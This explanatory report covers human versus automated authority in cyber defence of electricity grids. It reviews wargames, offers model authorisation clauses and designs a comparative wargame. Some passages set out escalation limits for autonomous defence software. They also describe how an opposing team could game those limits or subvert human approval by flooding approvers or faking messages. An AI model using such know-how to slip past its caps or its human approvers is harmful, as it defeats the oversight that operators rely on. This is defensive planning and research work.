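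PPD-20 required the United States to get consent from any country where it expected its operation to have effects. Officials could act without it only for military action that the president had approved, for self-defence if they notified the country afterwards, or when the president made an exception that met "a high threshold of need".

### Four principles for machine authority

The American and Japanese documents mostly govern what people may do. The July 2026 paper from Balsillie Papers is about software that chooses a defensive action by itself, particularly on electricity grids. It argues that people exercise their authority over such software when they design the system, because nobody decides at the moment of action. If an automatic disconnection causes a power cut, an investigator may find that no person ordered it.

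The first of the paper's four principles is an autonomy envelope, much like the action envelope described earlier. It also specifies a safe state for the software to fall back to if its sensors fail. On a grid, the software could filter traffic and isolate parts of a network, but it could change the protective devices that cut power to a faulty line only under "emergency authority". The paper doesn't say who would hold that authority, so a planner who copies the clause has to name someone.

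The second principle is that software must escalate to a person when an action crosses any one of several thresholds:

*t* > *T*, or confidence < *τ*(C), or risk > *τ*(R), or externality > *τ*(X)

Here *t* is apparently how long the software has acted alone, externality is the effect on other people's systems, and the other symbols are limits that the operator sets. If any one limit is crossed, the software must ask for approval or switch to a mode with fewer powers. High confidence therefore can't compensate for a large externality, as it could if the measures were averaged into one score. The operator should track how often the software escalates needlessly and how often it fails to escalate when it should.

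The paper gives no values for these limits, and its lists conflict on deception, such as feeding an intruder false data. Deception appears both among the actions software might take automatically and among those that should go to a person, so an operator would have to choose. Deception inside a decoy computer seems safe enough to automate, but false readings on a real control network could mislead the operator's own engineers.

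Under the third principle, outsiders must be able to reconstruct each decision. The logs should link the event, the data, the assessment and the action, and record which versions of the model and the rules were running. Under the fourth, neighbouring operators should agree on how to notify each other, and on common terms and audit standards. If two countries' grids are connected, isolating a substation in one country may disturb the other's grid, and engineers there might mistake the disturbance for an attack.

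### Model clauses for the grid

An authority that people can use in an emergency needs seven clauses. The examples below fill them in for two responses, using invented limits. The grid operator's chief executive would sign the first authority, and the government would issue the second to its defence minister.

| Clause | Isolating office computers | Disabling the rented servers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two independent detectors report that a program is erasing data | The attack threatens deaths or lasting damage to essential services, containment and blocking have failed, and the hosting company has refused or has not answered within 20 minutes |
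| Evidence | Both alerts, and a current maintenance calendar showing no planned erasure | A captured copy that takes orders from these servers, an analysis of what it does if it loses contact, a list of known users, and a written judgment about who is responsible |
| Action | Block the computer's traffic, except the connection staff need to restore it | Stop the controlling program on the named servers, without deleting data |
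| Limits | Twenty computers at a time, for four hours each, and never one in the control room | One operation, with no other targets; stop if it affects a hospital or a military warning system |
| Decision-maker | The software, within these limits; the shift engineer for anything more | The defence minister or a named deputy, after consulting the foreign minister and a lawyer; never software |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or when anyone changes the detectors without testing them | The standing authority after 30 days; each approval after two hours |
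| Report | The engineer's screen at once, and the director by morning | The prime minister and host country as soon as possible, and an oversight body within 24 hours |

The trigger has to be something staff can check at the time. If the trigger were "a serious cyberattack", the engineer and the director would argue about what counts as serious. A trigger based on two named detectors and a calendar leaves less room for disagreement, as long as someone keeps the calendar current.

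The second authority depends on several things the government must prepare beforehand. The minister can't consult a lawyer at 3 a.m. unless one is on call, and twenty minutes is a reasonable wait only if someone already has the hosting company's emergency number. Nobody may have seen the rented servers before the attack, but officials can collect contacts for the large hosting companies in advance and draft the request to the host country in that country's language.

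The 30-day expiry period in the second column makes the government decide again whether the crisis still justifies the power. The two-hour expiry period is there because the attacker may leave and the hosting company may rent the same server to someone else. If the military isn't ready within two hours, it has to check who is using the server and ask the minister again.

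## What past wargames show about speed and escalation

The model clauses for the grid will help only if people follow them. The defence minister has to wait twenty minutes for the hosting company to answer, and the chief executive has to keep the cap on disconnections even when frightened colleagues want to lift it. Such crises are rare and governments keep most of the details secret, so researchers study these choices in wargames, where people play leaders or commanders in an invented conflict and decide what to do as it unfolds.

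Wargames are better at revealing what could happen than at measuring how likely it is. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game designer Yuna Wong recalls that Thomas Schelling, who also worked on games at RAND, said even very intelligent people can't list the things that haven't occurred to them.

Wargames held since 2017 have put players through fast conflicts, attacks by unknown culprits and crises in which they could hand decisions to machines. None of the games described here ran the same cyberattack once with automatic responses and once with human approval, so they offer only indirect evidence on that choice.

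### Machine speed in a conventional conflict

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which RAND published in 2020, describes a wargame that Wong and her colleagues used to explore whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed. In the game, China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All sides had AI and autonomous weapons. It was a single game about a conventional conflict, fought mostly at sea.

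According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's published account, the United States opened with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. This had little effect because the carrier wasn't very modern. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set the missile defences on their ships to fully autonomous, and China simply watched.

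Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines to attack shipping and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down unmanned aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game.

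China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the two fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. China declared victory, and the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued. Wong had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but she found that the first human deaths made it "a different game".

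RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, however, misunderstanding seems to have done at least as much harm as speed. The AI's blockade baffled the Americans, and China may have thought that attacking unmanned ships and aircraft was fairly safe because nobody would die. Japan and the United States sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. Requiring human approval would not have prevented the sinking, because people had chosen it.

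Players also changed their machines' autonomy settings to signal resolve. The fully autonomous missile defences at the Senkaku exercises look like an example, and they drew no visible response from China. Outsiders can't easily see a software setting, and a rival that does learn of it may not know what it means. A government trying to signal resolve may also switch its defences to automatic before the software is ready to act alone.

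RAND judged escalation to be less likely when people make the decisions and most of the equipment at risk is unmanned. Japan and the United States mostly fought this way in the game. China did roughly the opposite, letting AI make many decisions while its own crews were in danger. But the more cautious side was at a disadvantage, because China could choose when to escalate while Japan and the United States had to react. An automatic strike on the rented servers would resemble China's arrangement if a hospital used those servers, because software would make the decision and a mistake would harm patients.

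The RAND game shows that a conflict can escalate out of control even when each side regards its next move as limited, and that an AI's unexplained decision can confuse an opponent trying to read it as a signal. The game can't show how much difference speed made, because RAND did not run the same conflict with slower machines. Other players might also have chosen differently at almost every step.

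### Why worried players gave authority to machines

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a much larger study, with 580 players in 115 teams. They tested three competing ideas about how cyber weapons affect the danger of nuclear war. One is that a country that fears a rival could hack its nuclear forces will use them before it loses control of them. Another is that uncertainty about such hacking makes leaders cautious. The third is that the main danger is leaders' overconfidence that their own cyberattack will work.

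Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an invented country, "Our State". In the first scenario, a neighbour with equal forces, including nuclear weapons, stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and sent in its security forces. In the second, the neighbour invaded and considered being the first to use nuclear weapons. Teams chose from sixteen types of action and explained their plans in writing, and players then answered surveys. The two scenarios took about three hours.

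The organisers varied only whether each country could hack the systems that carry orders to the other's nuclear forces. They assigned teams at random to one of four versions:

| What the organisers told the team | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country can hack the other | 28% | 0% |
| Only the rival can hack us | 28% | 0% |
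| Only we can hack the rival | 41% | 21% |
| Each can hack the other | 38% | 11% |

If the four groups were about the same size, 21% is roughly six teams and 11% is roughly three, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference between about nine teams with a way into the rival's systems and no teams without one is less likely to be chance.

These results are evidence against the idea that fear leads to early nuclear use. Among players whose team was vulnerable and couldn't hack the rival, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second thought the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

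Players were less doubtful about their own cyberattack, although the organisers had described both weaknesses in almost the same uncertain terms. In the second scenario, 82% of teams used their access to the rival's systems when only they had such access, and 92% did when both sides had it. Just over 30% of the teams without access included such an attack in their plans anyway. Many players thought a cyberattack would be less escalatory than other options because it was covert.

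The grid operator's government could make the same mistake about the rented servers. If military hackers have found a way in, ministers may overestimate the chances that the strike will work and that nobody will trace it.

Vulnerability to hacking also led some teams to pre-authorise junior commanders to launch nuclear weapons, or to propose automatic launch. They wanted to be able to retaliate after being hacked, and hoped these arrangements would deter the rival. One team authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command systems, and planned to tell the rival. Under that rule, a hack that killed nobody, or a false alarm about one, could have started a nuclear war.

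Automatic launch is an odd response to a hacked network, because the launch system would depend on software and sensors that the rival might also have hacked. The grid operator could face a smaller version of this problem if the attack took down its telephones. Managers who could not reach the shift engineer might want to give the software more authority just when its readings had become less reliable.

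No opponent responded to the teams' plans, so nobody saw what happened after a team automated its forces. Schneider and colleagues therefore rely on earlier research for their claim that automation could lead to accidental nuclear use. They also deliberately made the hacking tool unusually powerful. A real tool could probably block all of a rival's nuclear launches only if the rival's command system were highly centralised and had few backups. About 15% of players called themselves cyber experts and 16% nuclear experts, so the results describe a broad mix of educated people more than the officials who would make these decisions.

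### Responding before anyone knows who attacked

In two sets of wargames in 2025, players acted as a government that had suffered a deadly cyberattack and didn't know for certain who was responsible.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025. The aim was to find out what the United States would need to respond to a huge cyberattack involving AI. Fifty people took part in total, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers in a two-hour discussion.

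The exercise began with an attack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that run water and power supplies. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occurred around the world. Players had to recommend a response without knowing who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were still spreading.

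The response players wanted depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act quickly to prevent further Chinese moves, such as around Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected an AI had acted by itself, they needed China's rapid help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

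A rule that automatically retaliated against the most likely suspect could therefore punish the wrong country. If the real culprit were an AI agent that was still spreading, the strike might also alienate the government whose help was most urgently needed.

Players also looked for "no-regret" actions, which they would want to take no matter who was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defences of essential services and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. All of these are protective, though the last could include disabling other people's machines. Isolating the grid's infected computers would also be a no-regret action.

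An action that makes sense whoever the attacker is can still do harm. Players did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, whether the government could shut down only the riskiest systems, or how much an emergency shutdown would harm the economy, so they fell back on the government's general list of essential sectors. They wanted a plan, made before the crisis, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, but thought the United States had not done the work needed to write one.

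The exercises show what informed people felt they lacked, but they did not test whether the no-regret actions would have stopped the attack. The organisers also told players who was responsible after a week of game time. A real government might wait longer to find out, or reach an answer that its allies don't believe.

Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri ran three games for CSIS to study how leaders would weigh retaliation (*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, 2025). Experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played members of the American cabinet. Each game involved a different rival and a different attack, and ended with a vote on whether the country was at war.

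| Suspected attacker | Attack | Deaths | Certainty about the attacker | Players who thought the country was at war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | A winter blackout as fighting resumes in Ukraine | A few, caused indirectly | Security firms disagree, and US intelligence has no judgment yet | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned drinking water in Chicago as China blockades Taiwan | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
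| Iran | A breach of the Hoover Dam during fighting in the Middle East | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

The Russian game resembled the grid operator's situation because it involved an attack on electricity during a military crisis, with an obvious suspect. Some players were ready to accuse Russia and start to retaliate before they were certain. Others wanted to wait, partly because they would have to justify any use of force to allies. One player described the dilemma as "we need to stall for time, yet take forceful action".

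Players could see that waiting was risky, since Russia might take a slow response as permission to continue. But acting on the first plausible attribution was also risky, because one of the two security firms in the scenario thought the attackers might be activists based in Romania, an American ally. Some players wanted a response they could back away from if the attackers turned out to be criminals.

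Cyber retaliation was also slower than some players expected. Those playing intelligence and military cyber chiefs explained that they had no cyberattack ready to use against Russian infrastructure and would need weeks to prepare one, a delay that removing human approval would not have shortened.

In the Chinese game, the military crisis distracted players from the attack at home. They mentioned Taiwan 50 times and Chicago 11 times, and were eager to leave the domestic response to other agencies. A grid operator should expect its own government to be distracted too, so its permission to isolate computers shouldn't depend on reaching a minister at the start of a military crisis.

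Most players in all three games thought the attacker's intentions didn't matter much, and in the Iranian game especially they focused on the results of the attack. This suggests a risk of inadvertent escalation, because a state whose malicious software did far more damage than it intended could expect little allowance for the mistake.

Harding and colleagues caution against drawing broad conclusions from three games. The Iranian attack killed the most people, had the clearest culprit and came from the weakest rival, so it is unclear which of these made players so willing to use force. There were also few votes, and the Russian and Chinese games differed by only two "no" votes. The researchers would like to run 30 to 40 more games to separate the causes.

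Even so, the games have already influenced advice to Congress. In *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, Harding cites the confusion in these games as a reason for new policies. She recommends that the United States assume any cyberattack on essential services is meant to be destructive. She also wants the default answer to a proposed offensive cyber operation to be "yes", so that anyone who objects has to show it is too risky.

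The games support her complaint that officials lack a shared idea of a proportionate response. They don't show that a default of "yes" would work better, because no group played with that default. The players in the Russian game hesitated mainly because they were unsure who had attacked them, and assuming the worst about an attacker's intentions doesn't help identify the attacker.

### Whether cyberattacks provoke retaliation

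Schneider and colleagues reviewed case studies, experiments and wargames, and report little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. This also supports the earlier suggestion that *q*, the chance of one response setting off another, is fairly low when people decide.

In a 2019 survey experiment, *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, Kreps and Schneider found that members of the American public were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with similar effects. Jensen and Valeriano's *What Do We Know about Cyber Escalation?*, also from 2019, combined surveys with crisis simulations and concluded that cyber options tend to moderate a crisis. Survey respondents don't carry a leader's responsibility, but a leader has more time to investigate when the public isn't demanding revenge.

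The kind of damage seems to matter a good deal. In 2017 the US Naval War College asked players which cyberattacks they would regard as national security incidents. The attacks ranged from lost data to loss of life and nuclear fallout. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure* reports that players agreed many of the attacks, such as one that closed the stock markets, would be extremely expensive. But the researchers found no amount of purely economic damage that made players think of armed conflict.

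According to the Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017), the attacks most likely to become national security incidents were those on civilian nuclear plants and on sectors that much of the economy depends on. These attacks spread harm from one service to another and could put lives at risk far from the original target. The report lists energy among the sectors that most need government attention.

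This suggests a large difference between stage two of the four-stage scale, when the grid operator is losing data, and stage three, when people lose electricity. If fast containment keeps the power on, the government may not feel it has to retaliate. An automatic response inside the network could then slow a conflict down, while one outside it could speed a conflict up. No game has tested this directly. An automatic disconnection could also cause a blackout itself and push the crisis into stage three.

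The Naval War College later ran *Defend Forward* (2019), a game on whether the American strategy of disrupting attackers close to their source suited the finance and energy sectors. The game had two sides and between 50 and 100 players, but it ran only once, so it produced only one sequence of events.

The largest of these studies, *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026), analyses threats in 394 games with 1,090 players. Outside a game, it is hard to know whether a threat worked, because a country that doesn't attack may never have planned to. In the study's game, Tantalus, each player chooses an action before seeing the other players' threats. A player who receives a relevant threat can then change the action before carrying it out, so the researchers can count the attacks that threats prevented.

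Players preparing a cyberattack gave up as readily as those preparing a conventional one. However, players made threats much less often when they faced a possible cyberattack, apparently because they thought such attacks were inevitable. Threats of cyber retaliation were less effective than nuclear threats.

These results give some support to the idea of deterring cyberattacks, but they don't show that retaliation has to be automatic or even quick. A threat worked in Tantalus because a player heard it and had a chance to reconsider before acting. A government that uses an automatic counterstrike program doesn't have that chance. If a rival's warning arrives after the trigger conditions are met, the program will strike anyway unless someone has built in a pause.

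### Two exercises with AI in 2026

On 27 April 2026, the US Army brought 14 technology and cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise on defending its networks with AI agents. They came from companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. According to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the main task was to identify existing AI tools that could give defenders an advantage.

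The scenario was a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary used AI to launch repeated waves of attacks, adapting to the Army's defences faster than people could respond. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* reports that the group discussed which defensive processes might eventually run without people, and how to lure and manipulate an attacker's AI agents. Officials said the exercise was about protecting the Army's networks, not using AI to attack.

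Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, came away wanting a "risk acceptance continuum", which Breaking Defense describes as a scale for deciding how much AI agents may do alone as the threat grows. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested that the Army might accept more risk under a wave of attacks in wartime than in peacetime.

There is a good argument for such a scale, because waiting for approval usually does more harm during a fast attack. But mistakes can also do more harm in wartime. Isolating a healthy computer in a supply office may delay some paperwork in peacetime, and delay ammunition during a battle. A scale that gave software more freedom whenever the danger rose would be based only on the harm from waiting. The scale should also depend on what the affected computer is being used for at the time, and some actions might need more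 human control in war than in peace.

The exercise couldn't show that autonomous defence works. It was a seminar in which each executive made suggestions and officers and officials asked questions, and it didn't simulate the fighting in detail. No software had to tell an attack from routine maintenance, and nobody counted how many healthy computers an automated defence would have cut off. The scenario also assumed from the start that human defenders might be too slow. Several of the executives had useful experience but also a commercial interest in the answer, because their companies sell automated defences.

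The Army planned to test promising tools with two cyber defence units in trials of 30 to 90 days. These could provide some of the missing evidence if they measure wrong actions as well as attacks stopped.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a wargame held on 21 July 2026 about a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. Members of Congress played the American government, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played China. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

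The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. When the Americans strengthened the main transport sites, it attacked the ports again, along with the software and IT services that connect shipping companies with their customers. In the third round, it targeted poorly defended AI systems that planners used to schedule cargo. Its targets included the data those systems relied on and the steps at which people approved the systems' decisions.

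On the grid, an attacker might undermine human control by flooding the engineer with approval requests, changing the evidence on the screen or blocking the director's telephone. The plan therefore needs a second way to reach an approver and check what that person has seen. Replacing the approver with an automatic rule wouldn't solve the problem if the attacker can also change the data the rule uses.

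The game doesn't show how well AI can imitate China. Its rules rewarded moving tokens to poorly defended targets, so any capable player would probably have adapted similarly. CSIS also had no real Chinese decisions to compare with the agent's. The Americans were deciding where to place defences, so the game also provides little evidence about who should be allowed to respond once an attack begins.

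### What each game tested

RAND's 2020 game and the study by Schneider and colleagues came closest to testing the choice between human and machine control, because players in both could give machines more authority. But the players made that choice themselves, and teams that automated may have been more frightened or aggressive to begin with, so their later decisions don't show what effect automation had. To compare human and machine control directly, organisers would need to assign the type of control and keep the attack the same.

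| Game | What it tested | What it did not test |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2020 | How a conventional conflict might escalate when machines make fast decisions | The same conflict with slower machines, or containment of a cyberattack |
| Schneider and colleagues, 2023 | Whether being able to hack a rival, or being open to hacking, changes nuclear decisions | What happens after a team automates its forces |
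| CSIS, 2023 | Whether knowing how far a rival has adopted AI changes decisions in a crisis | Automatic systems responding to each other |
| Smith and colleagues, 2025 | What advisers want to do after a deadly attack by an unknown culprit | Whether the no-regret actions would work in time |
| Harding and colleagues, 2025 | How leaders weigh retaliation for a deadly cyberattack | The separate effects of deaths, attribution and the rival's strength |
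| Naval War College, 2017 | Which cyberattacks players regard as national security incidents | Whether a person or a machine should respond |
| Naval War College, 2019 | Whether disrupting attackers near their source suits the finance and energy sectors | Whether the result would be the same in a second run |
| Booth and Reddie, 2026 | Whether threats make players abandon planned attacks | Threats that a machine carries out automatically |
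| U.S. Army, 2026 | Which AI tools and policies executives would suggest | Whether the tools stop attacks, or how often they act wrongly |
| CSIS, 2026 | Where to place defences against an attacker that adapts | Who may respond to an attack, and how quickly |

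## Running a wargame to test the response plan

The grid operator and its government can run the comparison missing from those games by putting several groups of players through the same attack and varying only the response plan they must follow. Before anyone plays, the organisers should write down which results would make them change the plan, because unwelcome results are easy to explain away afterwards.

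The test needs two parts, one to show how fast software isolates a computer and one to show what ministers do when they are frightened. The operator first measures response times on a copy of its network, then uses them in a decision game with ministers.

### Timing responses on a copy of the network

The copy of the network needs the operator's real detection software and alert screens and at least one computer of each important type, and it must not be connected to the live grid. Engineers release a harmless program that spreads and overwrites dummy files, and let the automatic rules respond. They then switch the rules off and repeat the test with a shift engineer approving each action. Some runs should contain something that only looks like an attack, such as a contractor wiping old disks.

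Each run should log when the attack began, when the first alert appeared, when someone opened it, when that person decided, and when the isolation took effect. *Cyber Red/Blue and Gamified Military Cyberspace Operations* (Crabtree and Orr, 2019) describes a game built by MIT Lincoln Laboratory that records times in this way. Players defended a simulated organisation against automated attacks that arrived by email. They spent most of their time searching logs to work out what was happening, and once they understood it they decided and acted quickly. If the grid operator's engineers do the same, clearer evidence on the screen could save more time than removing the need for their approval.

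Those players used an invented log-search tool, which may have slowed them down. Crabtree and Orr warn that unrealistic tools can also teach players the wrong lesson, so the grid operator should use its real ones. The operator should also test engineers on ordinary night shifts. They will know they are working on a copy, but they needn't know which night the call will come.

The operator should keep the response time from every test, because an average doesn't show which responses were slow. Suppose the median response in forty night-time tests is nine minutes, but four take more than half an hour because the engineer is away from the desk. In the grid timeline, the attacker gets the administrator's password 28 minutes after the first alert, so those four responses would come too late to prevent it.

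The tests also supply the delays and error rates for the formula that compares acting at once with asking a person.

### Three plans on one clock

Each group of players works under one of three plans:

| Plan | Isolating the grid's computers | Disabling the rented servers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The shift engineer approves | The defence minister approves |
| Mixed | The software acts alone, up to its cap | The defence minister approves |
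| Automatic | The software acts alone, up to its cap | The software acts alone when its trigger conditions hold |

Comparing the approval plan with the mixed plan shows the effect of automating containment, and comparing the mixed plan with the automatic plan shows the effect of automating the counterstrike. The automatic plan is worth playing even if nobody intends to adopt it, because someone may propose it during a real crisis.

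A group could have six players: the shift engineer, the operator's director, the defence and foreign ministers, a government lawyer and a military cyber commander. They should sit in separate rooms and talk by telephone, because seating them at one table would remove the delay of reaching each other. An opposing team plays the rival government. A control team plays everyone else, including the hosting company, and works out the effects of each action.

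The organisers sort groups with similar experience into sets of three, then draw lots within each set to decide which group gets which plan, so that the more aggressive groups can't pick the automatic one. Each group plays only once, because it would recognise the false alarm the second time.

The game should run in real time. The attack takes 48 minutes from the first alert to the first erased file, so a three-hour session has room for the attack and the first round of reactions. Decisions take as long as the players need to make them. For steps the players don't act out, such as isolating systems, the control team draws a time at random from those recorded in the tests on the copy.

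The game's software also has to make the mistakes that the real software made in those tests. If one in ten isolations in the tests cut off a healthy computer, about one in ten should do the same in the game. Otherwise the organisers would be comparing error-free software with people who make mistakes.

The wargame also needs rules for counterstrikes. In one game used by the British military, each side gets "cyber points" and uses three to disable an air defence radar. In *Playing the Future*, Curry (2026) finds this too abstract and recommends a card for each capability. Each card lists the conditions for using the capability, how it reaches the target, how long it works and whom else it might harm. The card for the rented servers could state that the access lasts two hours, that a hospital shares the servers and that one attempt in four fails.

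A wargame is more realistic if attacks can fail. Curry describes the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, which cut off power to roughly 230,000 people for several hours. The attackers had also meant to injure operators and destroy equipment, but failed because their software contained the wrong network addresses.

### Writing the injects

An inject is a piece of news or information to which the players must respond. Every group should receive the same ones, written beforehand. For the grid, a script might look like this:

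| Game time | Inject | The truth | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:30 | A detector reports mass deletion on forty computers | A contractor is wiping old disks, and nobody put the job in the maintenance calendar | Response to a false alarm |
| 02:12 | A program is copying itself between office computers | The real attack has begun | Speed of containment |
| 02:35 | The program takes orders from two rented servers, and the hosting company isn't answering | A hospital uses one of the servers, which players can discover by asking | Care in choosing a target |
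| 02:50 | A security firm links the code to a country with no part in the crisis | The rival planted the clues | Response to a false trail |
| 03:00 | The operator loses its telephone link to the ministers | The attack has reached the telephone system | Whether people stay within their authority |

The control team needs to prepare an answer to each question a player is likely to ask, and set a delay before giving it. If the hosting company would take twelve minutes to reveal that a hospital uses its server, the player waits twelve minutes for that answer. Waiting then helps the player only if the information would have arrived in a real attack.

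In half the games under each plan, the false alarm should come after the real attack. If it always came first, every group would face the real attack just after being fooled, and might hesitate for that reason.

The pre-game briefing can reveal as much as the injects. In a 2025 game that Curry describes, South Korea's side learned from the briefing about earlier North Korean attacks that flooded networks with traffic. During play, North Korea hinted that it could do little else, then activated malware hidden in South Korean and Japanese military servers. The defenders could have searched for it but had prepared for another traffic flood. The grid briefing should therefore cover several kinds of attack, because players briefed only on data-erasing software would recognise the attack at once.

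### Letting the opposing team read the rules

The opposing team should receive the automatic rules in full, including the thresholds, the cap on isolations and the triggers for a counterstrike, because a real attacker might learn them from an insider or by buying the same software. The team should also get a day on the copy of the network to look for ways to abuse the rules. It could try to use up the cap with false alarms, keep the attack just below the thresholds, or make the hospital's server look like the source of the attack.

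The opposing team should attack human approval as hard as it attacks the software, for example by flooding the engineer with requests or faking a message from the director. Human control often depends on a communications link, which can be a weak point. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, ran two tabletop land battles at RAND, one as a baseline and one with AI-enabled vehicles. The rules allowed for countermeasures such as jamming, and remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that were easier to exploit than those of crewed or fully autonomous vehicles. Two games with armoured vehicles are weak evidence about electricity networks, but an opposing team that attacked only the software would give human approval an unfair advantage.

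When the team finds a trick that works in the game, engineers should try it on the copy. If it works there too, the flaw is real, no matter how artificial the game was.

### What to record

| Measure | How to count it | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Time to action | Minutes from the first alert until the response takes effect | Leaving out groups that never acted, which makes a slow plan look faster |
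| Damage | Computers erased, and hours of lost electricity multiplied by the customers affected | Ignoring power cuts that the operator's own containment caused |
| Wrong targets | Healthy computers isolated, and outsiders' systems disrupted | Adding the two together, since a hospital's server matters more than a clerk's laptop |
| Overrides | Each time a person stops or reverses the software | Assuming that the person was right |
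| Highest stage | The highest of the four stages of escalation that the conflict reaches | Letting judges who know which plan the group had decide the stage |

Observers should also note each time players depart from their plan, for example by striking the servers without the minister's approval. If players abandon the plan under pressure in a game, officials will probably abandon it in a real crisis too.

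To detect inadvertent escalation, the organisers can ask both teams to write a sentence after each major action. The group writes what it expects the rival team to conclude, and the rival team writes what it did conclude. If the group writes "limited self-defence" and the rival team writes "preparing to invade", the organisers have found a misreading that they would have missed by checking only the action log.

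### Why ten games prove little

Suppose the organisers count a game as serious escalation if it reaches stage three or four. This happens in 6 of 10 games under the automatic plan and 3 of 10 under the mixed plan. Chance could easily have produced this difference, even though serious escalation was twice as common under the automatic plan.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance alone could produce a split this uneven. If the twenty games, nine of which escalated, were randomly divided into two groups of ten, the escalated games would split at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time (a two-sided *p* of 0.37). Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5% before they treat a difference as real.

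The organisers can work out beforehand how many games they need. If the true rates of serious escalation are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation for the number of games under each plan is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% standard, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). For rates of 60% and 30%, the formula gives about 40 games per plan. Fisher's test is stricter and needs closer to 50. With ten games per plan, Fisher's test would detect a difference this large about one time in eight.

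Testing three plans with 40 games each requires 120 games and 720 players, not counting the opposing teams. The number of games is about the same as the number of teams in Schneider and colleagues' nuclear study, and far more than one grid operator could run. Several operators or allied governments could use the same script and pool their results.

Ten games without serious escalation are also weak evidence, because the true rate of serious escalation could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

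A small number of games is more useful for measuring time. If the mixed plan contains the attack eight minutes sooner on average, and times under each plan typically vary by about five minutes, eight games per plan are probably enough. Counting individual decisions helps less than it seems to, because decisions by the same group resemble each other. Ten games with twenty approval requests each produce 200 decisions, but if the correlation between decisions within a group is 0.2, those 200 carry about as much information as 42 independent decisions.

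A single game can still reveal a flaw. If the software disables the hospital's server once, the organisers know it can happen and can look for the cause.

### Language models as players

Wargames with human players are expensive, so organisers normally get one or two runs with one group of players, as Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) points out. Language models can play the same scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions. If the models behaved like people, organisers could easily run 40 games for each plan.

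An early large comparison of human and simulated players gave mixed results. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in a study also called *Human vs. Machine*, had 214 national security experts in 48 teams play through a crisis near Taiwan, and had three OpenAI models simulate such teams. Of the 21 available actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The simulated players agreed with each other too readily. Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices.

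More recent studies don't show that models have become reliable substitutes for human players. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the same briefings and options as students in four crisis games. The models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions, but only 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. Each decision had three to six options, so random guesses would have matched roughly 17% to 33% of the time. This is a harsh test, though, because apparently only one group of students played each role, and a second group might not have matched the first closely either.

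Models do better at predicting which way a change will push people. Zhu, Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o to repeat foreign-policy experiments first published in 2022 (*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, 2026). In one, people chose between policies described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. The simulated and human groups shifted in the same direction in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time, and the model may have encountered the published results in its training. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose what to test on people, and their evidence supports this modest use.

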